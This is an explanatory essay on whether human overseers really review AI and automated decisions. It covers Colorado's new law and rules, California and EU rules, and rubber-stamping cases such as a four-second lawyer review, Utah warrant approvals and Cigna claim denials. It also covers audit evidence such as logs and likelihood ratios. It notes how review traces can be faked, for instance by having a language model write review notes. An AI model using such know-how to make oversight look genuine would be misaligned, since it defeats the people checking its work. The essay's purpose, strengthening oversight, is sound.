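An overseer who always defers to the AI adds no check. The AI is wrong 5% of the time, whether it works alone or with a physician who always defers to it.

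Suppose instead that the physician forms their own view, and that every disagreement goes to a further test that always gives the right answer. As the question has only two possible answers, a mistake now survives only if the AI and the physician are both wrong, which happens with probability

0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%.

The physician is three times as likely to be wrong as the AI, but their opinion still removes 85% of the AI's errors. It also leads to a further test in 18.5% of cases, and the AI was right in most of these. If the tests are expensive or harmful, the arrangement may not be worth it.

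The benefit also depends on the physician and the AI making different mistakes. If the physician misses half of the AI's errors because both get the same cases wrong, 2.5% of the answers will still be wrong. A physician who learned the job by watching the AI might share even more of its mistakes.

The argument for deference is about which answer to act on when the physician and the AI disagree and nobody can investigate further, while the reply is about what the physician should contribute before that point. A physician can therefore form a view, record the disagreement and still let the AI's answer stand.

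For example, a physician might read a patient's file, think the dose looks high, recall that the AI has nearly always been right about doses, and approve the prescription renewal with a note. This is independent judgment as long as different information in the file, such as a mention of kidney disease, would have led them to withhold approval. A physician who never opens the file may have equally good reasons to trust the AI in general. They would change their policy if the AI's record got worse, but nothing about this patient could change their decision.

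Blanket deference also tends to weaken the case for deferring. An AI's accuracy figures may no longer apply after a company updates it or a new group of patients starts using it. If every overseer defers, their decisions provide no evidence that its accuracy has changed, so the employer has to test the AI in some other way.

In some jobs, the AI may be so much better than human reviewers, and further tests so costly, that nobody should review individual cases. An overseer who believes this should tell the employer, who can then drop the review or move the overseer to testing the system. The overseer shouldn't keep signing approvals that other people take for a second opinion.

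### Colorado's two proposals

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists in unusual detail what counts as evidence that a person rather than a machine made a decision. It concerns automated tools used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it replaces a broader 2024 law that the state never implemented.

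The Act applies only if a tool "materially influences" one of these decisions, meaning its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. A company using such a tool must notify people, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and allow them to ask for human review. A company can therefore avoid these duties by showing that a person made the decision without giving the output much weight.

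These rules determine whether the law covers a decision, but they do not assess the individual reviewer. A recruiter could ignore the AI's score and make a terrible choice, or follow it blindly and hire the best candidate. The same kinds of evidence could help an employer assess an overseer, though this is an inference, if a natural one.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two possible standards. Both presume that an output such as a score or recommendation is a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The presumption also covers outputs that screen the information the decision-maker sees. The standards differ in how the company can try to rebut the presumption.

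| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the output is only a minor factor | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. It is not enough that other factors mattered more. | It was not a substantial factor. It may qualify if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. |
| What to consider | Whether the person reviewed the output before deciding, whether the decision matched it, whether they saw the primary evidence, and whether their judgment was independent | Whether the person analysed other information, whether the output played a much smaller role, whether the other information fitted the outcome, and whether the person had subject understanding and authority |
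| Evidence for the company | The person recorded a judgment before the output was available, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade. Other persuasive evidence of independence also counts. | The person independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, and the person had the necessary authority and subject understanding. |

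Suppose a recruiter sees that an AI has scored an applicant 41 out of 100, then reads the application, interviews the applicant and turns them down. Under Standard 1, the company would need other persuasive evidence of independence, because the recruiter saw the score before recording anything and reached a decision that matched it. Under Standard 2, reading the application and interviewing the applicant would probably be enough if the recruiter understood the job and had authority to decide. The law blog Byte Back (2026) likewise judged that companies would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy with their current practices.

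Standard 2 covers three of the five conditions of independent judgment: access to evidence, competence and authority. It leaves out time, and it does not really test whether the evidence made a difference. An ordinary interview may be consistent with either hiring or rejecting the applicant, so a recruiter could conduct the interviews, reject everyone who scored below 50, and appear to have satisfied every item on the list.

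Standard 1 gets closer in one respect, because a person who recorded a judgment before the output was available cannot have copied it. But it also counts a decision against the AI as evidence for the company, so the physician who rejects outputs at random would provide such evidence about 50 times in 1,000. Counting such decisions makes some sense for deciding whether the law applies, since an AI's recommendation to hire evidently did not cause a rejection, but it would be a bad way to identify good reviewers.

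Both standards may also leave a gap around AI-written summaries. The Act does not count a tool as automated decision-making technology if people use it only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A recruiter could therefore read a summary of each application instead of the application itself, and the company might argue that the summary was substantial information other than the score. Standard 1 at least tests whether the recruiter saw the primary evidence.

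### The criticism and the adopted rules

Technology companies had objected to the law's reach before the department proposed anything. In July, the trade association CCIA (2026) complained that the Act's threshold was much lower than California's, which requires that a tool replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective signs of meaningful human involvement, such as the authority to consider further information and reject a recommendation.

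The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October, but kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the choice but said the presumption confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who reached the AI's conclusion on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", and that this would weaken the incentive to have people review anything.

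The running example supports the point about correlation, since a careful reviewer agrees with a good AI almost every time. The conclusion about incentives is weaker. The presumption only requires the company to produce evidence, and the company has the records. Under Standard 2, careful review lets a company escape the Act's duties, so a company that dislikes them has a reason to pay for careful review and document it.

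By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Rejected applicants have reason to worry about a lenient standard. If a company decides for itself that its recruiters judged independently, it may send no notice, and the applicant may never learn that there was a score to challenge.

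The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. In that version, the presumption applies when a tool produces something like a score or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". It no longer requires the outcome to match the output. If the quotation is accurate, the trigger the Chamber disliked is gone, but the presumption is broader because it also covers a recruiter who saw the score and decided against it. The company can then cite the disagreement as rebuttal evidence.

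The rest of the rebuttal evidence mostly follows Standard 2. The company can show that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Neither of the August standards mentioned time. Adding it is an improvement, because a recruiter may have the authority and expertise to judge 400 applications but be unable to do it in one afternoon.

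In one example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the company can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of the review. If the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the company would have no rebuttal.

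So the final version covers the four conditions that an employer can largely arrange, but it still does not directly test whether the evidence could have changed the decision. A general rule may not be able to do more, because a regulator can get interview notes and working hours from a company far more easily than it can find out what a recruiter would have done with a different application.

### Whether anyone can enforce them yet

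Staney's article of 3 December describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. The Act and the rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Companies get 60 days to correct a violation where correction is possible.

A court order currently bars enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), the attorney general then agreed to a pause because the legislature was working on changes.

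The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, which includes the new Act. The attorney general may not investigate or otherwise act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As the order stands, the attorney general cannot later pursue companies for what they did during the pause.

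The order gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to make its request. Counting from 19 November, the deadline would be 17 December, or later if the adoption is not yet final under the order. The Act may well take effect before anyone can enforce it.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

The Act uses a separate test for what happens after an unfavourable decision. If a covered tool materially influenced the decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Holland & Knight (2026) summarise the definition in the signed Act. The reviewer must:

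- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the primary evidence
- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
- have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors.

This comes closer to describing a good overseer than the rules on material influence do. It covers evidence, competence and authority, and its ban on defaulting to the output roughly matches the condition that the evidence must make a difference. A reviewer who would uphold the system's decisions whatever the evidence showed is defaulting to it, even if they occasionally reverse one for appearances. Upholding nearly every decision does not prove that a reviewer is defaulting, because the decisions may have been right.

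The definition sets no time requirement for reviewing a case. The adopted rules set deadlines, which Staney lists as 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, but a company can meet both and still give its reviewer only two minutes per case.

The Act requires human review to be done by a trained person with authority to override the decision. It also requires that person to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. Crenshaw argues that the department's rules on human review are more prescriptive than the Act, but counts only training and authority among the Act's requirements. A trained manager with full authority who glanced at the score and confirmed the rejection would meet those two requirements but not the others.

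The Chamber has a better case for flexibility on the tools a reviewer can use. According to Staney, the adopted rules prohibit AI from assisting in the review. This prevents a company from having one system approve another's work and calling the result human review, but it may also make the reviewer worse at the job. The screeners in the MIT Solve experiment made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, and a reviewer with a 300-page file could reasonably want software to find the relevant pages. Still, the independence may be worth a possible loss of accuracy to someone whose complaint is that a machine has already judged them.

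The two tests also apply at different times. If a recruiter judged the application independently, the tool may fall outside the Act, in which case the applicant has no right under it to a review. If the recruiter copied the score, the applicant can ask for the human judgment that the first decision lacked.

### California and Europe

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

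A California company therefore gets credit when its reviewer studies the AI's output, whereas a Colorado company has to overcome a presumption once its reviewer has seen it. The hiring manager's role in Colorado's example would probably exempt the tool from California's rules, even if the company didn't show that the score was a minor factor. California's test has the same weakness as Standard 2, because a person can analyse everything and still be unwilling to depart from the AI's answer.

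Europe's older rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click a button. Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token involvement does not count. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

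The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and argued that employees in its risk team had made the decisions. The court concluded that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. It ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work.

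The Uber ruling resembles Colorado's approach in that the company needed evidence about its reviewers beyond the fact that they existed. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule can still apply to the score even if a bank employee formally decides on the loan.

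Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

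Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will mainly govern what the system allows an overseer to do, so a company could build a very good override button and still employ an overseer who never intends to use it.

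## Rubber-stamping and the audits that look for it

A fast approval is rubber-stamping only if the review could not have led to rejection, so an expert's glance can be a real review.

Auditors can rarely observe what an overseer would have done with a different file. They usually have a log of when the overseer opened each file, when they decided and what they decided. The log is most useful for working out whether there was time for a review at all. If a reviewer has to read w words and cannot read faster than v words a minute, the review takes at least

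w / v minutes.

A very fast reader, at 650 words a minute, needs 92 seconds to read a 1,000-word file. A reviewer who approved it after 20 seconds did not read it all in that time.

People can dispute how much of the file the reviewer needed to read, and whether the reviewer had already read some of it elsewhere. Courts and researchers have had to deal with both problems, mostly in work unrelated to AI.

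### A lawyer's four-second review

In 2011 the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000, which its client Midland Funding had bought from a bank. Bock then sued the firm, arguing that no lawyer had properly reviewed the case against him. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, federal judge McNulty (2014) described how the firm prepared its lawsuits.

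Midland sent the firm basic data about each debtor. Software checked whether the debtor was dead, bankrupt or without a verifiable address. Non-lawyer staff checked that the suit was within the legal time limit and in the right county, then generated a one-page complaint from a standard form. One lawyer, Ralph Gulko, approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints. He saw the draft on one monitor and a summary of the debtor's details, with any warnings, on the other. If the two matched and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which signed the complaint and sent it for filing.

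The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400, and on some days as many as 1,000. Even without the four-second record, the daily count would have shown that his reviews were short, because reviewing 673 files in eight hours without a break allows only 43 seconds for each.

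Gulko's ten rejections suggest that his four-second check may have been a real review for typing errors, even if it was a rubber stamp for everything else. The check could apparently stop a complaint with a wrong name or a bankruptcy warning, but it could not stop one whose client had no right to the money, because neither screen would have shown him that.

### Why the court blamed the review and not the automation

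The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits American debt collectors from misleading people, and courts apply it to lawyers who collect debts. Earlier cases had established that a collection letter on a law firm's letterhead is misleading if no lawyer was meaningfully involved in sending it. In one of them, the lawyer had spent perhaps a few seconds on each account. McNulty extended the rule to lawsuits. Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has

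1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to form a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support it.

McNulty saw nothing wrong with using software and non-lawyer staff, and wrote that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". The problem was that the lawyer's signature implied a professional judgment that nobody had made. The complaint began by stating that Midland owned Bock's account, but no person or computer at the firm had checked the document that supposedly transferred it. Nobody had read Bock's card agreement either. The complaint also described the bank as a defendant, an error McNulty attributed to the standard form.

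The four seconds were therefore only part of the evidence. McNulty said he might have given them less weight if the lawyer had learned the documents' contents some other way. But both sides agreed that no lawyer had worked on the case before Gulko opened the file.

The firm replied that the complaint was true. McNulty considered this irrelevant because, by signing the complaint, the firm had implied that a lawyer had properly reviewed it, and that was false. The court therefore judged the firm only on its process, and Bock did not have to prove, as he would in a negligence claim, that a proper review would have prevented any harm.

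An AI company that tells customers a person reviews every output makes a similar promise. This Act would not usually apply, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, so improving the AI would not make the promise true.

### The appeal and the 2017 ruling

Pressler appealed. Two federal agencies sided with Bock, arguing in a joint brief that the lawyer had reached no professional judgment, according to the case summary in CFPB's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the other agency was the Federal Trade Commission.)

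The appeal court did not decide whether four seconds was enough. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in an unrelated case that people cannot sue in federal court over a breach of a statute unless it caused them concrete harm. Neither side had raised this issue, but Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, explained that the court had to consider it anyway. The court set aside the judgment and sent the case back to McNulty.

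Pressler now argued that Bock had lost nothing, since he did not deny owing the money and had settled the debt with a lawyer's help. The firm said only its client had reason to complain if the review was poor. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, rejected this argument. A debtor who wrongly believes that a lawyer has studied the case may pay for a lawyer or accept a bad settlement. The Act did not entitle Bock to have a lawyer review the claim, but it entitled him not to be misled about whether one had. McNulty decided to restore the judgment, with agreed damages of $1,000.

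The part of that ruling on standing to sue may now be weaker. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Holds Confusion Without More Is Not Enough to Confer Standing* (2024) reports that the same appeal court has since rejected a claim under the Act in which confusion was the only harm. A debtor in Bock's position might therefore have more trouble bringing a claim today. This doesn't affect McNulty's reasoning about what counts as a review.

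### Utah's search warrants

Bock's case concerned one lawyer and one file, while *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined about 33,500 applications for search warrants in Utah. Police officers submit a sworn statement of facts, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause for a search. The target of the search usually doesn't know about the application, so nobody argues against it. Like an AI overseer, the judge receives finished work that is usually acceptable and has to decide quickly whether to approve it.

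Utah's electronic system records to the second when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The opening time matters because an application may wait hours before a judge gets to it. The researchers obtained these times for 119 judges from March 2017 to January 2020 and matched them to the text of the approved affidavits.

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten approvals took less than a minute.

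| Decision | Reviews | Median | Mean | Mean without the 17 longest reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

Several innocent explanations account for little of the speed. The median approval still took only 3 minutes and 11 seconds after excluding applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, which are short and formulaic. Counting only first submissions, which leaves out corrected versions of applications judges had already read, raised the median for approvals by three seconds. The electronic system doesn't explain the speed either, since a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

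The researchers do not accuse the judges of pure rubber-stamping. Judges denied about 6% of first submissions, and their denials took more than twice as long as their approvals. We would expect this pattern from a judge who reads quickly until something looks wrong, though a denial also takes longer because the judge has to give a reason.

The differences between judges are harder to explain. Some approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Several police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers avoid strict judges when an application is weak, strict judges see stronger applications than lenient judges do, and their standards probably differ even more than the approval rates suggest.

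### Did the judges read the affidavits?

Longer affidavits should take longer to read, but the correlation between an approved affidavit's length and the time the judge spent on it was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.066 when length included only the sections that stated the facts, which an algorithm picked out. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says the weak correlation suggests "a perfunctory reading".

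This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clock keeps running when a judge leaves a file open. Even without the 17 longest reviews, the approvals include one that lasted 43 hours. Suppose that every judge reads every word at the same speed, that the time needed for reading varies with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and that interruptions unrelated to length add a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The correlation between length and recorded time would then be

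2 / √(2² + 30²) ≈ 0.07.

The 2 and the 30 are invented, but they show that a correlation this low is possible even if every judge reads everything. The researchers also plotted only the approvals that took ten minutes or less, which long interruptions can't explain, and still saw no clear pattern. When they controlled for other factors, every ten extra words added about a second, a statistically significant effect. That is about 600 words a minute, roughly the speed of someone scanning a page for particular words.

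Comparing each approval time with the time needed to read the affidavit avoids the problem with the correlation. The median affidavit has 979 words, which an average adult would read in about four minutes. The facts make up about half of it, or 465 words, and a judge could read them at an ordinary pace within the median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds. So the typical approval time is consistent with a judge skipping the boilerplate and reading the rest.

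Judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were no shorter than the others, with a median of 1,008 words, 438 of them stating facts. The median approval in this group took 43 seconds, which is barely enough time to scan the facts. In that time, the judge also had to make a decision and complete the steps needed to issue the warrant.

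The researchers read 40 of these affidavits, chosen at random. One contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts in support of a night-time raid in which the police would enter without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, and nobody can read 3,500 words a minute with any comprehension. In another case, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone". The warrant didn't state whose phone it was or where it was. The affidavit did name somebody, and anyone who compared it with the warrant would have noticed the omission.

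The researchers also read 231 approved applications from the whole period. They expected most to be justified, and reported several that lacked a proper basis or nearly did. That is some evidence that fast review let bad applications through. Comparing these with rejected applications would have been most useful, but the researchers could not check what judges were catching in those because Utah keeps the text of approved applications only.

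### Three minutes or twelve?

The Utah judiciary disputes these findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had identified inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant on average.

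The researchers' three minutes and the 12 minutes could both be correct. KSL's article also calls the three minutes an average, but it is a median, the time that half of reviews fall below. The 12 minutes is presumably a mean, the total time divided by the number of reviews. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine applications and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes during a hearing, the median is three minutes and the mean is 12.

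The researchers' own data follow this pattern. The longest recorded review lasted about 126 days, though the judge was clearly not reading for all of that time. Only 17 of the 33,465 reviews account for about 60% of the recorded time, and removing them cuts the mean from 22 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 3 seconds. The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes falls between these two means.

Older data from the same system show the same gap. According to Utah Public Radio, judges approved nearly 9,400 warrants in the year from April 2017. The mean review time was about eight minutes, but nearly 60% of the approvals took less than three. For the following year, The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that judges approved half of more than 10,000 warrants in less than three minutes, and hundreds in under 30 seconds. Both sets of figures came from a public records request by the Libertas Institute, a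 think tank.

The judiciary's claim about the mean and the researchers' claim about the median could therefore both be right. The judiciary's complaint about inaccurate data may be more serious. Some judges had reported that the software logged them out during a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, a long review would look short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that their version of the data would probably not show it.

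The statement, as KSL quotes it, does not specify the inaccuracies, the period that the 12 minutes covers, or how the judiciary treated files left open. The judiciary could settle much of the argument by publishing its own median and the share of approvals that took under a minute.

As the researchers acknowledge, even perfect data would not settle the main disagreement, because nobody has established how long a proper review takes. Some of the lawyers, judges and police officers who saw their results thought the system was broken, while others thought it was working as it should, with experienced judges quickly approving applications that officers had prepared well.

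### Cigna's claim denials

A mean review time is much more informative when it is very low. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to check claims. It checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the treatment. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. According to company documents that the reporters obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

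The overseers here were approving the system's recommendations to refuse payment, so rubber-stamping worked against patients. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that colleagues signed denials in batches of 50 without opening patients' files.

The 1.2-second mean limits how many claims could have received a long review. Since no review can take less than zero seconds, the share lasting at least t seconds cannot exceed the mean divided by t (Markov's inequality). At most 1.2 / 60, or 2%, of the claims could therefore have received a full minute. The 12-minute mean in Utah does not show that most reviews were long, because a few very long reviews can produce that mean even if nearly all the others take seconds.

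Cigna called the reporting misleading. The company described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, not AI, and pointed out that the reviews happened after patients had been treated. The timing affects how much harm a wrong denial did, but not whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor adds nothing when the treatment is plainly outside the policy. That would justify letting the software deny such claims openly, provided the law and the policy allow it.

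Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide how Cigna's doctors worked. As in Bock's case, the outcome depends largely on what the company had promised.

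### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. It gave the figure when introducing a feature that lets software handle many of the approvals. Anthropic introduced the feature partly because people who see constant requests stop paying close attention to them.

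The 93% approval rate does not show that users stopped paying attention, though that would be a plausible reaction. Most requests are harmless, such as a request to run a test, and a careful user would approve them. Utah's judges approved the same share of first submissions, and the careful reviewer in the running example of 1,000 outputs approves about 97%. To judge the users, we would need to know how many requests should have been refused and whether users refused them.

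An auditor who looks only at approvals can also wrongly conclude that people have stopped overseeing an agent. In a separate study of how people use its agent, Anthropic found that experienced users let it act without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole.

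### Australian ministers and the unread file

Australian courts have inferred from the short time spent on a review that the decision-maker did not properly consider the case. The immigration minister can personally cancel a foreign citizen's visa but must by law actually think about the case, which judges call an "active intellectual process". In Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection (2017), the Full Federal Court found that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on the cases of two men, with material running to hundreds of pages. The court inferred that the minister could not have properly considered both cases in that time, and the cancellations were invalid. In Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection (2019), it reached a similar conclusion about a decision that took about 11 minutes.

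The average adult reads 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite. At that speed, a person can read about 10,000 words, or 40 double-spaced pages, in 43 minutes. Reading every page of both files would have taken a minister several hours.

The weak point in this calculation is the number of pages the minister had to read. Officials summarise files for ministers, and a good summary may contain everything that matters. A minister might also have studied the papers on an earlier day. An inference from the time spent therefore depends on the other evidence, and a minister who had read the file earlier could rebut it with evidence of that, which Gulko did not have.

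These cases also show why a fixed minimum review time would be a poor rule. Eleven minutes would be a very long time to review a Utah warrant, but it was too short to decide whether a man could remain in the country.

### What time and approval logs can establish

A very short approval time can show that no review took place, provided the log is accurate, the reviewer had not studied the material elsewhere, and the file contained something they needed to read. An employer auditing the Utah physicians could compare the time for each approval with the length of the patient's file, set aside any renewals the physician had already discussed with a colleague, and ask about the rest. The employer could also check the individual times against the daily total. A physician who approves 600 renewals in an eight-hour day cannot have averaged more than 48 seconds each, even if the log shows that every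 file was open for ten minutes.

When a reviewer takes a long time to decide, that shows only that they had enough time for a review. They may have read every word, but they may also have been away from their desk, or have read it all with no intention of rejecting anything.

Approval rates have a similar limit. Let A be the share of outputs that the overseer approves and p the share that are wrong. Even if every rejection catches an error, the overseer's catch rate cannot exceed

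(1 − A) / p.

The rubber-stamper in the running example approves 99.9% of outputs, and 2% of outputs are wrong, so they catch at most 5% of the errors (0.001 / 0.02). An employer who knew the error rate could work this out without reading any files. At an approval rate of 93%, the same calculation gives a limit below 100% only if more than 7% of outputs are wrong. A low approval rate does not prove that the review is good, since rejecting outputs at random also lowers it.

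If the logs look suspicious, the auditor can open the quickest approvals and look for mistakes that any reader would have noticed, as the researchers did when they found the iPhone warrant. This works only if the employer has kept the files and they contain such mistakes. A very reliable AI may not have made any, so the employer may need to plant some.

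## What evidence can show that a review was genuine

An employer can check whether an overseer really reviews the AI's work by planting mistakes in it, logging which documents the overseer opens, asking for written reasons, or having a second person review the same outputs. There is no agreed way to do this. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no shared metrics. They also found that the governance literature does not measure oversight.

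### The likelihood ratio

A review can leave traces, such as a log entry, a note or a rejection. A trace is evidence of genuine review to the extent that it is more likely under genuine review than under rubber-stamping. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

P(trace | genuine review) / P(trace | rubber-stamping).

A trace with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. A ratio above 1 favours genuine review, and a ratio below 1 favours rubber-stamping. The odds that a review was genuine, after seeing the trace, are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

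Suppose the Utah physician's software logs whether the physician opened the patient's medication history before approving a renewal. Suppose also that physicians who review properly open it 95% of the time, and rubber-stampers open it 20% of the time out of habit. The likelihood ratio for an opened history is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. If the employer began with even odds, the probability of a genuine review rises to 83%. If the physician did not open the history, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.80, or one sixteenth, and the probability falls to 6%.

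Then the physicians learn that the employer checks this log, and the rubber-stampers start opening the history 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an opened history drops to 1.06, so seeing one raises the employer's estimate that the review was genuine only from 50% to 51%. (These percentages are invented.) How easily someone can fake a trace therefore matters as much as how reliably a real review produces it.

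An employer with several traces can multiply their ratios only if the traces are independent within each type of reviewer, and often they aren't. A rubber-stamper who opens every document for show will probably type a stock note as well, so the note adds much less evidence than its ratio suggests.

### Records of which documents the overseer opened

Software can collect these records automatically, but only while the review is happening. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen on the screen. Royce Priem commented that no later documentation can reconstruct this if nothing captured it.

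File-access records are much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did. A physician who never opened a file did not read it there, but opening a document without reading it takes only a second or two and can leave the same record as a real review.

Which documents the overseer opened can matter more than how many. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one incorrect figure, and limited how many figures it could look up in the sources. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With a single lookup, it picked the incorrect figure about twice as often as it would have by chance. It caught every error that it checked against the source, so its lookups were a good record of its checking, but a person can open the right document and still not compare the figures.

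Eye-tracking gets closer to what a person actually read, but it has the same weakness, because someone determined to approve everything could presumably look in all the right places too. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked airport screeners to reject bags more readily. The screeners' eye movements indicated that the instruction changed how they decided but not how well they searched.

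### Written reasons

The employer can require a sentence or two explaining each decision. "No concerns" is about as likely from a rubber-stamper as from a careful physician, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. A note that the patient has felt dizzy since June, and that the physician checked the blood pressure readings before approving, is much more informative, especially if the AI's recommendation did not mention the dizziness, because then the physician could not have copied that detail from it.

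Written reasons used to be quite hard to fake, because writing a specific note about a file meant reading some of the file. Now a language model can write such a note in seconds, so an employer who relies on written reasons needs to know whether overseers have access to such a tool.

Mistakes in a reviewer's stated reasons can be more revealing than the reasons themselves. If the file lists a dose of 40 mg but the AI's summary and the physician's note both give 20 mg, the physician probably relied on the summary for the dose. Someone who read the file carefully would rarely make the same mistake.

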